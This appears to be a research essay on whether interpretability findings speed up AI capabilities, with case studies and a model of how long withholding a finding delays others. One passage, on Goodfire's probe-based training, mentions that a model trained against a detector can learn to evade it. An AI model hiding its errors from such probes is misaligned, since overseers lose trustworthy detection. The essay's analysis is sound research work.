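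Researchers have described three ways a finding could lead to a capability gain. An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might give a capabilities researcher an idea. Or an interpretability tool might speed up ordinary development, because engineers who can see whether a model has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner. Redaction could slow the direct route by hiding technical details. It would do little to stop a finding from inspiring other researchers, since a rough idea may be enough, and keeping a tool from developers would mean keeping it from safety teams as well.

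Hobbhahn and Chan considered foundational insights the riskiest findings, because these could change how developers design and train networks. They thought detection methods such as probes were less risky, and that further examples of a known kind of circuit carried very little risk. Risk can vary within a topic too. They expected a general understanding of superposition in transformers to be more dangerous than a method for separating the overlapping concepts afterwards, because that understanding might lead to designs that need a tenth of the computing power.

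A risky finding may still be worth publishing if withholding it would be worse. If deceptive models are the main danger, and people can catch them only by understanding their internal reasoning, spreading interpretability could justify some acceleration of capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan rely on the same comparison when they discuss breakthroughs that make models both cheaper to run and easier to interpret.

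Hobbhahn and Chan wanted separate decisions because projects differ in how far they advance alignment compared with capabilities. They also expected a few of these decisions to account for most of the impact. The history of language models supports this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much various innovations had reduced the computing power needed for training. Two innovations accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, on a scale that counts every doubling equally. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Neither was an interpretability finding, and the estimate extrapolates from small experiments. Hobbhahn and Chan added that the benefits are just as uneven, so an author who holds back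 a rare major finding may also be holding back a rare major gain for safety.

### Attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more systematic way to judge whether publishing research that people could misuse leads to more harm or less.

They first considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. They told researchers to ignore one popular version of this argument, that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasoned that way, nobody would ever hold back. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

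Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. Of the parts of a release, a deep insight is most useful to experts who narrowly missed it, code to people with less skill, and trained weights to people who can't afford the training.

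Defenders also need a defence that works and that they can afford to deploy widely. Some knowledge gives them very little help. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In other cases a defence exists but is expensive to deploy. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

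Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, but suggested that the framework could also cover people who use a technology carelessly. When an interpretability finding also speeds up capabilities, the "attackers" would be developers who build stronger systems without being able to control them. The leading companies might find a better training method on their own, and small firms couldn't afford to use it at scale, so publication would probably be most useful to well-funded developers just behind the leaders. The defenders would be safety teams, many of whom work for the same companies, so it is hard to favour one side by choosing who receives a finding.

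### Why software flaws are a poor model

People who find a flaw in software usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. OpenAI borrowed this custom in 2019, when it delayed releasing the weights of its larger GPT-2 models and called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays over software flaws often last only about a month.

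Shevlane and Dafoe argued that disclosing flaws works for software because of conditions that AI research often lacks. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

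The table sets their account of software beside an interpretability finding that improves training, a case they did not discuss.

| Question | Software flaw | Finding that improves training |
|---|---|---|
| Would others find it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific results | Perhaps, and the leading developers are the likeliest to |
| Who can use it? | Almost anyone, once somebody shares working code | Developers who can train large models |
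| Does a full defence exist? | Usually, and often within weeks | No; safety teams can only try to keep up with stronger models |
| How does the defence spread? | Often by automatic update | Each developer decides whether to adopt new safety measures |

A delay in publishing a software flaw ends when the repair is ready. A delay in publishing an interpretability finding has no such endpoint unless a safety team has a definite task to finish first, such as building a monitor for models trained in the new way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) repeats the old warning for AI systems that carry out research by themselves, and notes that no public benchmark measures whether these systems help attackers or defenders more.

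### Choosing a different project

Stephen Casper gave Hobbhahn and Chan a different answer. He said that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it, because even unpublished work can lead to misuse or attract imitators. He would often choose projects that are more robustly good, and would leave risky ones to people with no stake in the profits. This condition would exclude anyone who holds shares in a company that sells models, and so perhaps many of the people best placed to study leading models.

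*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that researchers can study plenty of important and neglected safety problems without advancing general capabilities. When they can study a problem only in a more capable model, they can wait for others to build one.

Deciding early makes it possible to stop a project before there is a result that could leak or that people would have to keep secret for years. The project is also easier to give up before the researcher has spent a year on it or needs the paper for a job application. Biosecurity rules require early review of some projects too.

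But researchers know least about a finding when they are choosing a project. Nanda, who also put the choice of project first, still wanted a check before release because harm can be hard to predict. He considered superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and well worth the risk of advancing capabilities. A strict version of Casper's advice might rule out that work and any safety benefits from it.

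Refusing a project early also rules out the intermediate options of redacting a finished result, delaying it or showing it to a safety team. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that people can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish, which favours withholding when they are very unsure. Researchers can also return to an abandoned project, but they would still have to do the work. Casper's advice makes most sense when a project's aim already shows the danger, such as finding out which circuits make training faster. It is harder to apply to basic questions, where the risk depends on the answer.

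### Can anyone judge a finding before release?

Hobbhahn and Chan admitted that the effect of a finding is often hard to predict and advised unsure authors to ask someone more senior, but experience may not help much. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed 25 researchers 45 pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had done better in experiments. Five people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. With so few pairs, the panels' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Even the best performer on each topic, chosen afterwards, averaged only 60%. An AI system trained on earlier results scored 64.4% on the same pairs and 77% on a larger set.

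These experts saw only descriptions of the ideas, so their results weaken the case for Casper's early decision more than the case for deciding once the experiments are done. Authors seem to judge finished work better. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked people who had submitted several papers to a leading 2023 conference to rank their own work. Over the following 16 months, the papers that authors ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. The rankings also predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did.

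This is encouraging, but an author who guesses between two papers will rank the more important one first half the time. Citations also measure attention, which a paper can get without making any model stronger. Authors also have little at stake when they rank their own papers, but admitting that one is dangerous may prevent them from publishing it. *Rejoinder* (2026), which discusses the same conference experiment, warns that optimism and strategic incentives bias authors' predictions about their own work.

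A later result already casts doubt on Hobbhahn and Chan's own ranking, which placed probes among the less risky methods because detection methods usually don't have major implications. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations, which uses probes for training. The team trained probes to imitate an expensive grader, a large model with web search, and then used the probes' scores as rewards. Grading each correction this way was about 90 times cheaper. The finished system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, though only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself becoming more accurate. The rest came from probes flagging likely errors and the model correcting them as it wrote.

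Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this kind of problem. They advised researchers to judge a whole line of work and what it might lead to, because later papers can remove the weakness that made the first one look harmless. For example, some critics dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but other teams soon built models that were easier to direct. Their advice is good, but it weakens the case for deciding finding by finding. An author who must judge everything that could follow from a probe is close to judging the whole field of probes, which is nearer to what Soares asks for.

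Researchers could replace some of the guesswork with measurement. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that they test how much a method improves both a safety score and general capabilities, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Goodfire's method would look harmless on this test, since hallucinations fell while the model's standard benchmark scores held steady. But Prasad and colleagues present the method as a way to train models on many tasks that are expensive to grade, and testing one model can't show what other developers will do with it.

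Small tests can also understate gains that grow with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated a gap of about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models. So an author who finds no gain in a small model has only weak reassurance, though a large gain is good reason to worry.

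Dangerous findings are probably also rare, so many of the findings that reviewers flag would be harmless. Suppose that 10 findings in 1,000 would greatly speed up capabilities, and that reviewers catch 8 of them but also wrongly flag a tenth of the other 990. They would flag 107 findings, and 99 of those would be harmless. Authors could release those 99 later under differential publishing, but the work might never happen under Casper's advice.

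### Keeping a record

A better test would use interpretability papers. Authors and outside experts would write down how likely each finding was to help capabilities, once when the project was proposed and again before release. A few years later, somebody would check which findings developers had used. Comparing the accuracy of the two sets of forecasts would show how much people learn by waiting, and so how much information Casper's early decision gives up.

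*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure that would produce some of this evidence. A committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would decide whether to redact a result, share it only with vetted people or delay it. The committee would fill in a form recording who might misuse the result, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and when to reconsider the decision. It could not approve a restriction until the form was complete. Each restriction would appear in a public log with the names of the people who approved it, and outsiders could appeal to a new committee. Navaie therefore puts the burden of justification on people who want secrecy, while Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution by default.

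Even a careful log would be incomplete. Companies rarely disclose which papers shaped their training methods, so the log would miss some harm. And if a committee never releases a finding, nobody outside it can learn whether the finding was dangerous.

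## Do interpretability findings speed up AI capabilities?

A log of this kind would take years to fill, but published papers already contain some of the evidence. People who argue about whether interpretability speeds up capabilities often mix up three claims. These are credit (the builders of a better system say an interpretability finding helped them), adoption (leading models now use the resulting method), and acceleration (the gain came sooner than it would have without the finding).

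Readers can easily check whether a capabilities paper credits an interpretability finding, because the credit is in print. Outsiders can check whether a model uses the finding if the model's design is published, but otherwise they mostly have to guess. Whether the finding sped up capabilities depends on what other researchers would have done without it, which nobody can observe. This last question matters most to an author deciding whether to publish, because a finding that doesn't speed up capabilities doesn't leave safety research with less time.

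### Induction heads

The best-known case starts with attention. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a component called an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The head compares the token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

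output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each query, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so developers have good reason to look for a method that needs less computation.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads that continue repeated patterns. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it, so "sat" is marked with "cat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head finds the token marked with "cat" and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

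Researchers at Anthropic suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. These heads form early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improves. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) added causal evidence from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Removing the induction heads reduced both models to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

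Olsson and colleagues presented this work as safety research, hoping that reverse-engineering models would help people fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones.

### H3 and Hyena

Less than ten months later, a group based mainly at Stanford used the account of induction heads to design a cheaper alternative to attention. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know why state space models were worse than transformers at language. A state space model keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at every token:

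*x*ᵢ = *A x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *C x*ᵢ + *D u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the current input, *x*ᵢ the memory and *y*ᵢ the output, and *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are grids of weights. Because the memory does not grow, the computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. But the model may discard information that is needed later.

The team tested existing designs on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that skills of this kind account for most in-context learning. In the induction task, the model must recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". The table lists the scores beside each design's perplexity on ordinary web text, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

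| Design | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (a transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | not applicable |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They built H3 to do both. One of its memories holds the last few tokens and another can hold information for the whole text:

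output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_long(SSM_recent(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Suppose the text contains "a 3". When the model reaches "3", the recent memory still holds "a", and the inner multiplication stores "3" in the long memory. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication retrieves "3".

H3 cut the gap with the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4, but the last column of the table weakens the case for crediting induction heads with the whole gain. Gated State Spaces had done badly on both recall tasks, but with two ordinary attention layers it beat the transformer and came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. This is only one comparison, between models of about 125 million parameters, but it suggests that two attention layers supply most of what the older design lacked. The paper's other main contribution, a faster way to run state space layers on graphics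 chips, was not based on induction heads.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) and described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Hyena alternates between a long convolution, which mixes each token with all earlier tokens in proportions that depend only on distance, and a gate, which multiplies the result by numbers computed from the input. At about 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. It ran twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but had no speed advantage on short texts. The team did not test language models above a billion parameters.

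As a rough calculation, suppose that training normally becomes twice as efficient every year. Using 20% less computation makes training 1.25 times as efficient, which is worth a little under four months of normal progress. The leading models would gain those months only if the saving held at their scale and nobody else had found it in the meantime.

### What became of these designs

The saving looked less certain by the end of 2023. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) compared Hyena with a more modern transformer, training both with the same recipe. At about 360 million parameters, Hyena's perplexity was 10.07, worse than the transformer's 9.44. Across the designs they studied, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena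 model 20 times its size.

Work on induction heads had rightly led designers to test recall, but the tests Hyena passed were too easy. Each test sequence required only one answer, from a small vocabulary, while ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, addressed a weakness of H3 and Hyena, which both mix tokens according to fixed rules. Mamba's rules for updating its memory depend on the input, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. Gu and Dao drew part of their intuition from the induction task and built on H3's layer. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

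Related designs have since appeared in large released models. Gated DeltaNet, whose designers presented it as an improvement on Mamba's successor, makes up three of every four attention-type layers in Qwen3-Next, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports that the model performs comparably to a conventional 32-billion-parameter model with less than 10% of the training computation. But Qwen3-Next also activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time, so the new layers explain only part of the efficiency gain.

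Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, thought Qwen3-Next was worse than the 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-Next had left open whether such hybrids improve reliably with size. In his view, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026 with 397 billion parameters, showed that Gated DeltaNet scales well and can produce state-of-the-art models. According to SemiAnalysis, 45 of Qwen3.5's 60 layers use Gated DeltaNet and 15 use attention.

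*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined the internals of hybrid models and found that the full-attention layers developers have kept still look up the earlier information, while the layers that use less compute help determine what to look for. Fu and colleagues had built H3 to take over that lookup.

There is therefore strong evidence that designers credited interpretability research. Hyena's acknowledgments, as quoted in the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, list research on the mechanisms of transformers among the things without which the work "would not have been possible". The architectures that were adopted are later relatives of H3, rather than H3 or Hyena. It is doubtful that the interpretability findings sped up progress. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall in machine learning back to 1969, and designers would have looked for alternatives to attention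 anyway because it requires so much computation on long texts. Research on induction heads probably helped them decide which weakness to fix first. That may have saved some time, but nothing in these papers suggests it saved much.

### Attention sinks and register tokens

Softmax makes an attention head's weights add up to 1, so the head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. Many models learn to put this weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Researchers call this an attention sink.

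The discovery had an immediate use. A developer can save memory in a long conversation by keeping only the most recent tokens, but this makes the model less accurate. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) showed that also keeping a few of the first tokens makes the model stable again. The researchers also trained two models with 160 million parameters, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training example. Both learned about equally well, but the model with the dedicated token needed to keep only that token and the recent ones. The finding reduced the memory needed for long conversations but did not make the model better at predicting text.

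Developers have since built the idea into released models. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss gives every attention head a learned sink score *s*₀, which competes with the scores *s*ⱼ of the real tokens:

weight on token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₀) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ))

The model discards any weight that goes to the sink. If three tokens each score 0 and the sink scores 3, the tokens together get about 13% of the weight, whereas with ordinary softmax they would get all of it.

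Gated attention reaches a similar result by multiplying the head's output by a gate, which is often close to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested versions of this on models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and the best versions improved the models and removed the sinks. Adoption is clearer here than for induction heads. Alibaba uses gated attention layers in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, and MaxText, a library of model code, documents the layers as identical in the two models.

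It is less clear how much credit interpretability deserves for the improvement. The researchers who tested gates knew and cited the work on sinks, but they found the improvement by comparing variants. They attribute it partly to the extra flexibility a gate adds, which is unrelated to sinks. Gates had also long been standard in neural networks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists several other remedies, including changes to softmax and to training. An engineer who notices a sink can try these without knowing its cause, which is not always the same. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink to particular components of one family of models and found that other models have sinks without those components.

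This history also provides little evidence about safety researchers' choices. The researchers who studied attention sinks in 2023 aimed to make models cheaper to run in long conversations. They had no safety reason to withhold their work, so a secrecy policy among alignment researchers would not have affected it. The work shows that studying a model's internal workings can help capabilities, but the researchers intended that help, so it was not an externality.

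Vision models provide a similar example. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens. Researchers noticed that large vision transformers were using some patches of plain background to store intermediate results, which degraded the information about what those patches showed. Adding a few spare tokens, called registers, gave the network somewhere else to store these results. Christopher Potts of Stanford University counts this among interpretability's successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but he gives no figures for the gain and does not discuss how soon someone would have found the fix by trial and error.

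### Features as rewards

In the cases so far, people read a finding and then built something else. Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations uses an interpretability tool as a working part of training. Prasad and colleagues applied it to Gemma 3, an open Google model, in the version with 12 billion parameters:

1. Gemma answers questions that call for many facts. A larger Google model with web search labels the claims true or false, and also labels attempts to correct or withdraw the false ones.
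2. The team trains probes on Gemma's activations to predict these labels. One probe finds factual claims, another decides whether each is false, and two more grade corrections and retractions.
3. During reinforcement learning, Gemma writes an answer. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma writes several possible corrections or retractions.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each attempt. The grading probes score the copy's activations, and those scores become the reward.

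The frozen copy is used because a model trained against a detector can learn to evade it. The model cannot change the copy's activations, so it has to change what it writes. The probes still worked on the model after training, which suggests that it had not learned to hide its errors from them.

Training took about 360 steps and cost about $2,500. For the same money, the larger model with web search could have graded only three to five steps. The team measured the 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 test questions, with the system choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. About 35 percentage points of the fall came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote, which stopped one error from leading to others. Another 12.5 came from the corrections themselves, and the rest came from improvement in the model itself. With the probes running and corrections inserted, the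 untrained model hallucinated about 31% less, so roughly half the benefit required no change to the model.

Goodfire tested one mid-sized model on one problem. The probes also learned from another model's judgments, so they may reproduce its mistakes. No public evidence shows that a leading developer uses the method.

Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. If Goodfire's method carries over from hallucinations to other tasks, as Prasad and colleagues expect, developers could train models at much lower cost on work that now needs an expert grader.

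Goodfire also has larger ambitions, and is keeping some related work private. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns from mathematical text written in pirate slang. The company wants to separate the mathematics from the slang within the training update and keep only the mathematics. It expects "a dramatically better return to scale" from such control. Although this is a forecast by a company selling the technology, Goodfire is openly saying that interpretability should make training more productive.

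### The range of reported gains

Many researchers outside Goodfire also use interpretability to improve models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, first posted January 2026) surveys over 200 papers on using mechanistic interpretability to change models, and sorts the uses into alignment, capability and efficiency. Many of the capability methods first find the components responsible for a skill and then strengthen or retrain only those.

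Some of the reported effects are large for the size of the change. One team improved a model's language understanding by retraining 0.01% of its parameters. Another trained a single pattern to add to a model's activations and matched the reasoning performance of a model fully trained by reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that results like this occur because the original model already has much of the ability, and further training mainly teaches the model when to use it.

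Other teams use measurements of a model's components to reduce the compute and memory it needs. They skip layers that barely change the model's activations, or store less important layers in fewer bits. Some have identified the attention heads that retrieve information from long texts, so the other heads can keep a short, fixed-length memory. Researchers studying grokking have built measures that show when a network is learning the general rule even though its test score has not moved. Developers can use these measures to judge whether a training run is worth continuing.

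This is a much longer list than anyone could have written in 2023, but its length depends partly on what counts as interpretability. Zhang and colleagues include methods that only rank components by the size of their activations or weights. Engineers who want to shrink a model would use similar rankings even if nobody were studying circuits.

The survey also describes limits. Tracing behaviour to individual components becomes prohibitively expensive above about 100 billion parameters, so developers of the largest models cannot simply copy what works on small ones. Changing a few neurons can damage a model's overall language ability. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rapid progress of language models mainly to larger models, more data and more computing power.

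### The sceptics and Potts's reply

Lawrence Chan, commenting on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, was sceptical that interpretability had sped up capabilities. He recalled that worry about H3 was one of the reasons he and Marius Hobbhahn wrote their post about publication, but he thought H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. Researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, and he knew of no case in which it had produced a real advance, let alone one that lasted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation tend to beat designs that build in human insight.

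Crediting interpretability research in a paper is weak evidence of its influence for other reasons too. Researchers cite work that makes a design look principled, and readers can mistake an explanation found afterwards for the original motivation. Citations can also understate the influence of interpretability research, because a company may use a finding without citing it.

Potts replied to this kind of scepticism in August 2025, in an essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He listed improvements that he credited to interpretability, from an image classifier in 2013 to H3, and denied that such improvements must build in human assumptions. His best example concerns how a transformer keeps track of word order. Early models gave each position its own code. Researchers studied what these models had learned, saw the limits of this scheme and found others that helped make today's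 very long inputs possible. Enlarging the old scheme would not have worked.

That answers the Bitter Lesson fairly well, since a finding can remove an obstacle to scaling. Potts is less convincing when he says that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and counts even informal analysis as interpretability. That definition almost guarantees that interpretability is behind most progress, and it covers much ordinary engineering that no safety researcher could have withheld.

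The table grades the main cases on the three claims.

| Finding and method | Credit | Adoption in leading models | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, H3 and Hyena | Strong: both teams tested designs on tasks tied to the finding | Only through later relatives | Doubtful: recall tasks are decades old |
| Induction heads, Mamba and later hybrids | Partial: one source of ideas among several | Yes, in Qwen3.5 | Doubtful: the cost of attention already drove the search |
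| Attention sinks, learned sink scores | Strong: the method gives the sink a place of its own | Yes, in gpt-oss | Plausible, but of unknown size |
| Attention sinks, gated attention | Partial: the gain came from comparing variants | Yes, in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 | Doubtful: gates were already common |
| Register tokens | Good, according to Potts | Not established | Unknown |
| Probes, features as rewards | Direct: the probes are part of the method | None known | Too early to judge |

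Chan's claim about scaling has held up least well. Hybrid models partly derived from H3 now work at 397 billion parameters, although developers had to bring back attention to achieve this. His doubt about acceleration is still reasonable, since none of these cases shows a clear speedup.

Another commenter on the same post thought the sceptics were asking the wrong question. In their view, interpretability had rarely produced lasting gains for capabilities, but it had done no better for alignment, and more papers had tried to use it for capabilities. They wanted researchers to study models' values directly, so that any use of the results would probably help alignment. Someone replied that a single workable idea could matter a great deal in alignment but may add little in capabilities if researchers there already have many ways to make progress, a claim that can't be settled by counting papers.

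### Measuring safety and capability separately

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends scoring safety and general capability separately, which would replace some of this argument with measurement. The comparison needs a baseline, because more capable models do better on many safety tests anyway. Suppose that models with a capability score of 60 usually score 50 on a safety test, and models with a capability score of 70 usually score 58. If a method raises a model's capability from 60 to 70 and its safety from 50 to 58, the safety gain is only what the baseline predicts. A method that raises safety to 58 while capability stays at 60 has improved safety with no measured gain in capability.

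Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for their own purposes. They want anyone who changes a model's internal workings to report side effects along with the main result. For instance, a change meant to improve mathematical reasoning should come with tests of general knowledge and safety. These reports would also show when a safety method made a model more capable.

Whether an interpretability finding counts as speeding up AI capabilities can depend on the choice of tests. Goodfire's method improved factual accuracy but left standard benchmark scores unchanged. If factual accuracy counts as a capability, the method raised the capability and safety scores by the same amount.

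A larger problem is that before-and-after scores only catch methods that improve a model directly. Many interpretability results are explanations, which can improve capabilities by giving other people ideas. Olsson and colleagues' account of induction heads changed no model, so it would have scored zero on both counts. It affected capabilities later, when other people designed H3 and Mamba with it in mind.

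### How much of the 2023 claim survives

In 2023 Neel Nanda said that interpretability had done little for capabilities, and others in the debate put the effect at almost nothing. This still fits the public evidence on the pace of AI progress. None of the cases here looks comparable to the largest known savings in training compute, which came from the transformer and from better balancing model size against data.

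Interpretability findings have now influenced important models. OpenAI and Alibaba have both released models with attention layers that address a problem people found by looking inside earlier models. Safety research has a weaker link to these models, through induction heads, H3 and Mamba, and probably had little effect on when they arrived. Leading developers keep many of their designs secret, so the effect could be larger than the public cases suggest.

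The 2023 record is a poor guide to how quickly developers can use methods like Goodfire's. Fu and colleagues needed months to turn an explanation into a new kind of network, and others needed years to make related networks competitive. But a developer who reads about a probe that supplies rewards can try it on an existing model with an existing training program for a few thousand dollars.

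## How much time does withholding a finding buy?

When developers can try a new method within days of reading about it, the researchers who found it have an obvious reason to withhold it. But withholding only works until another group finds and publishes the same result. Its value therefore depends on the rediscovery time, which is how long others would take to find the result themselves.

### A simple model of the delay

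Suppose an author holds a finding for up to *D* months and then publishes it. Other groups may find it in the meantime. The simplest assumption is that they are equally likely to succeed in any month, however long they have been looking, and that the average wait is *m* months. The chance that nobody has found the result after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/*m*). A moment counts as delay only if nobody has found the result yet, so adding up these chances over the holding period gives the expected delay:

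expected delay = ∫₀ᴰ e^(−*t*/*m*) d*t* = *m*(1 − e^(−*D*/*m*))

If the author withholds the finding for 12 months and others would take an average of *m* = 6 months to make it themselves, the expected delay is 5.2 months. If others would take an average of only 2 months, the expected delay is 2.0 months. The table gives the expected delay in months for other cases. All the values of *m* are illustrative, because nobody has a good estimate for interpretability findings.

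| Average rediscovery time | Held for 3 months | Held for 6 months | Held for 12 months | Held for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 24 months | 2.8 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 15.2 |

Withholding a finding gains at most *m* months on average, even if the author never publishes it. When *m* is short, most of that delay comes from the early months of withholding. If *m* is 2 months, withholding the finding for 3 months achieves more than three quarters of the delay that permanent secrecy would.

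### When the delay is worth its cost

Delay also has a price, because safety researchers outside the circle have to wait too. Let *h* be the harm per month once developers everywhere can use the finding to build stronger systems, and *b* the benefit per month once every safety researcher can use it. Let *s* be the share of that benefit that survives when the author shows the finding only to a few trusted people, and *c* the fixed cost of reviewing the finding and keeping it secret. Withholding pays if

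expected delay × (*h* − (1 − *s*)*b*) > *c*

With illustrative values of *h* = 3, *b* = 5, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 2, in arbitrary units, each month of secrecy prevents 3 units of harm and gives up 2.5 units of safety benefit, for a net gain of 0.5. A 12-month hold then gains 2.6 if *m* is 6 months, which exceeds the fixed cost of 2, but only 1.0 if *m* is 2 months. It breaks even at a rediscovery time of a little over four months.

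In this example the finding helps safety more than capabilities, yet restricting its circulation is still better than publishing it in full. Full publication is worth 5 − 3 = 2 units a month, while restricted circulation is worth 2.5, because it keeps half the benefit and avoids the harm. Hobbhahn and Chan's rough test, whether a finding advances alignment more than capabilities, compares publishing with telling nobody, so it leaves out restricted circulation.

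The result is just as sensitive to *s*. If the trusted circle keeps less than 40% of the safety benefit, every month of secrecy does more harm than good, whatever the rediscovery time. If it keeps 70%, a 12-month hold does more good than harm even when *m* is 2 months. Authors have little control over how fast other people work, but they can raise *s* by choosing a better circle.

### If the other group says nothing

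In the model, whoever rediscovers the finding publishes it. A company might instead use it in training and tell nobody. The harm then starts at rediscovery, but outside safety researchers still wait the full *D* months, and the author still thinks nobody else has the finding.

Let *q* be the harm that one silent rediscoverer causes, as a share of the harm from full publication. The gain from withholding becomes

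*h* × (*D* − *q*(*D* − expected delay)) − (1 − *s*)*b* × *D* − *c*

In the case that favoured withholding, with a 12-month hold and *m* at 6 months, an average of 5.2 months of the hold pass before the rediscovery and 6.8 after it. If the rediscoverer does no harm (*q* = 0), withholding comes out 4 units ahead after costs. If the rediscoverer does as much harm as publication would (*q* = 1), withholding prevents 15.6 units of harm but loses 30 units of safety benefit, a large net loss. Withholding breaks even when *q* is about a fifth.

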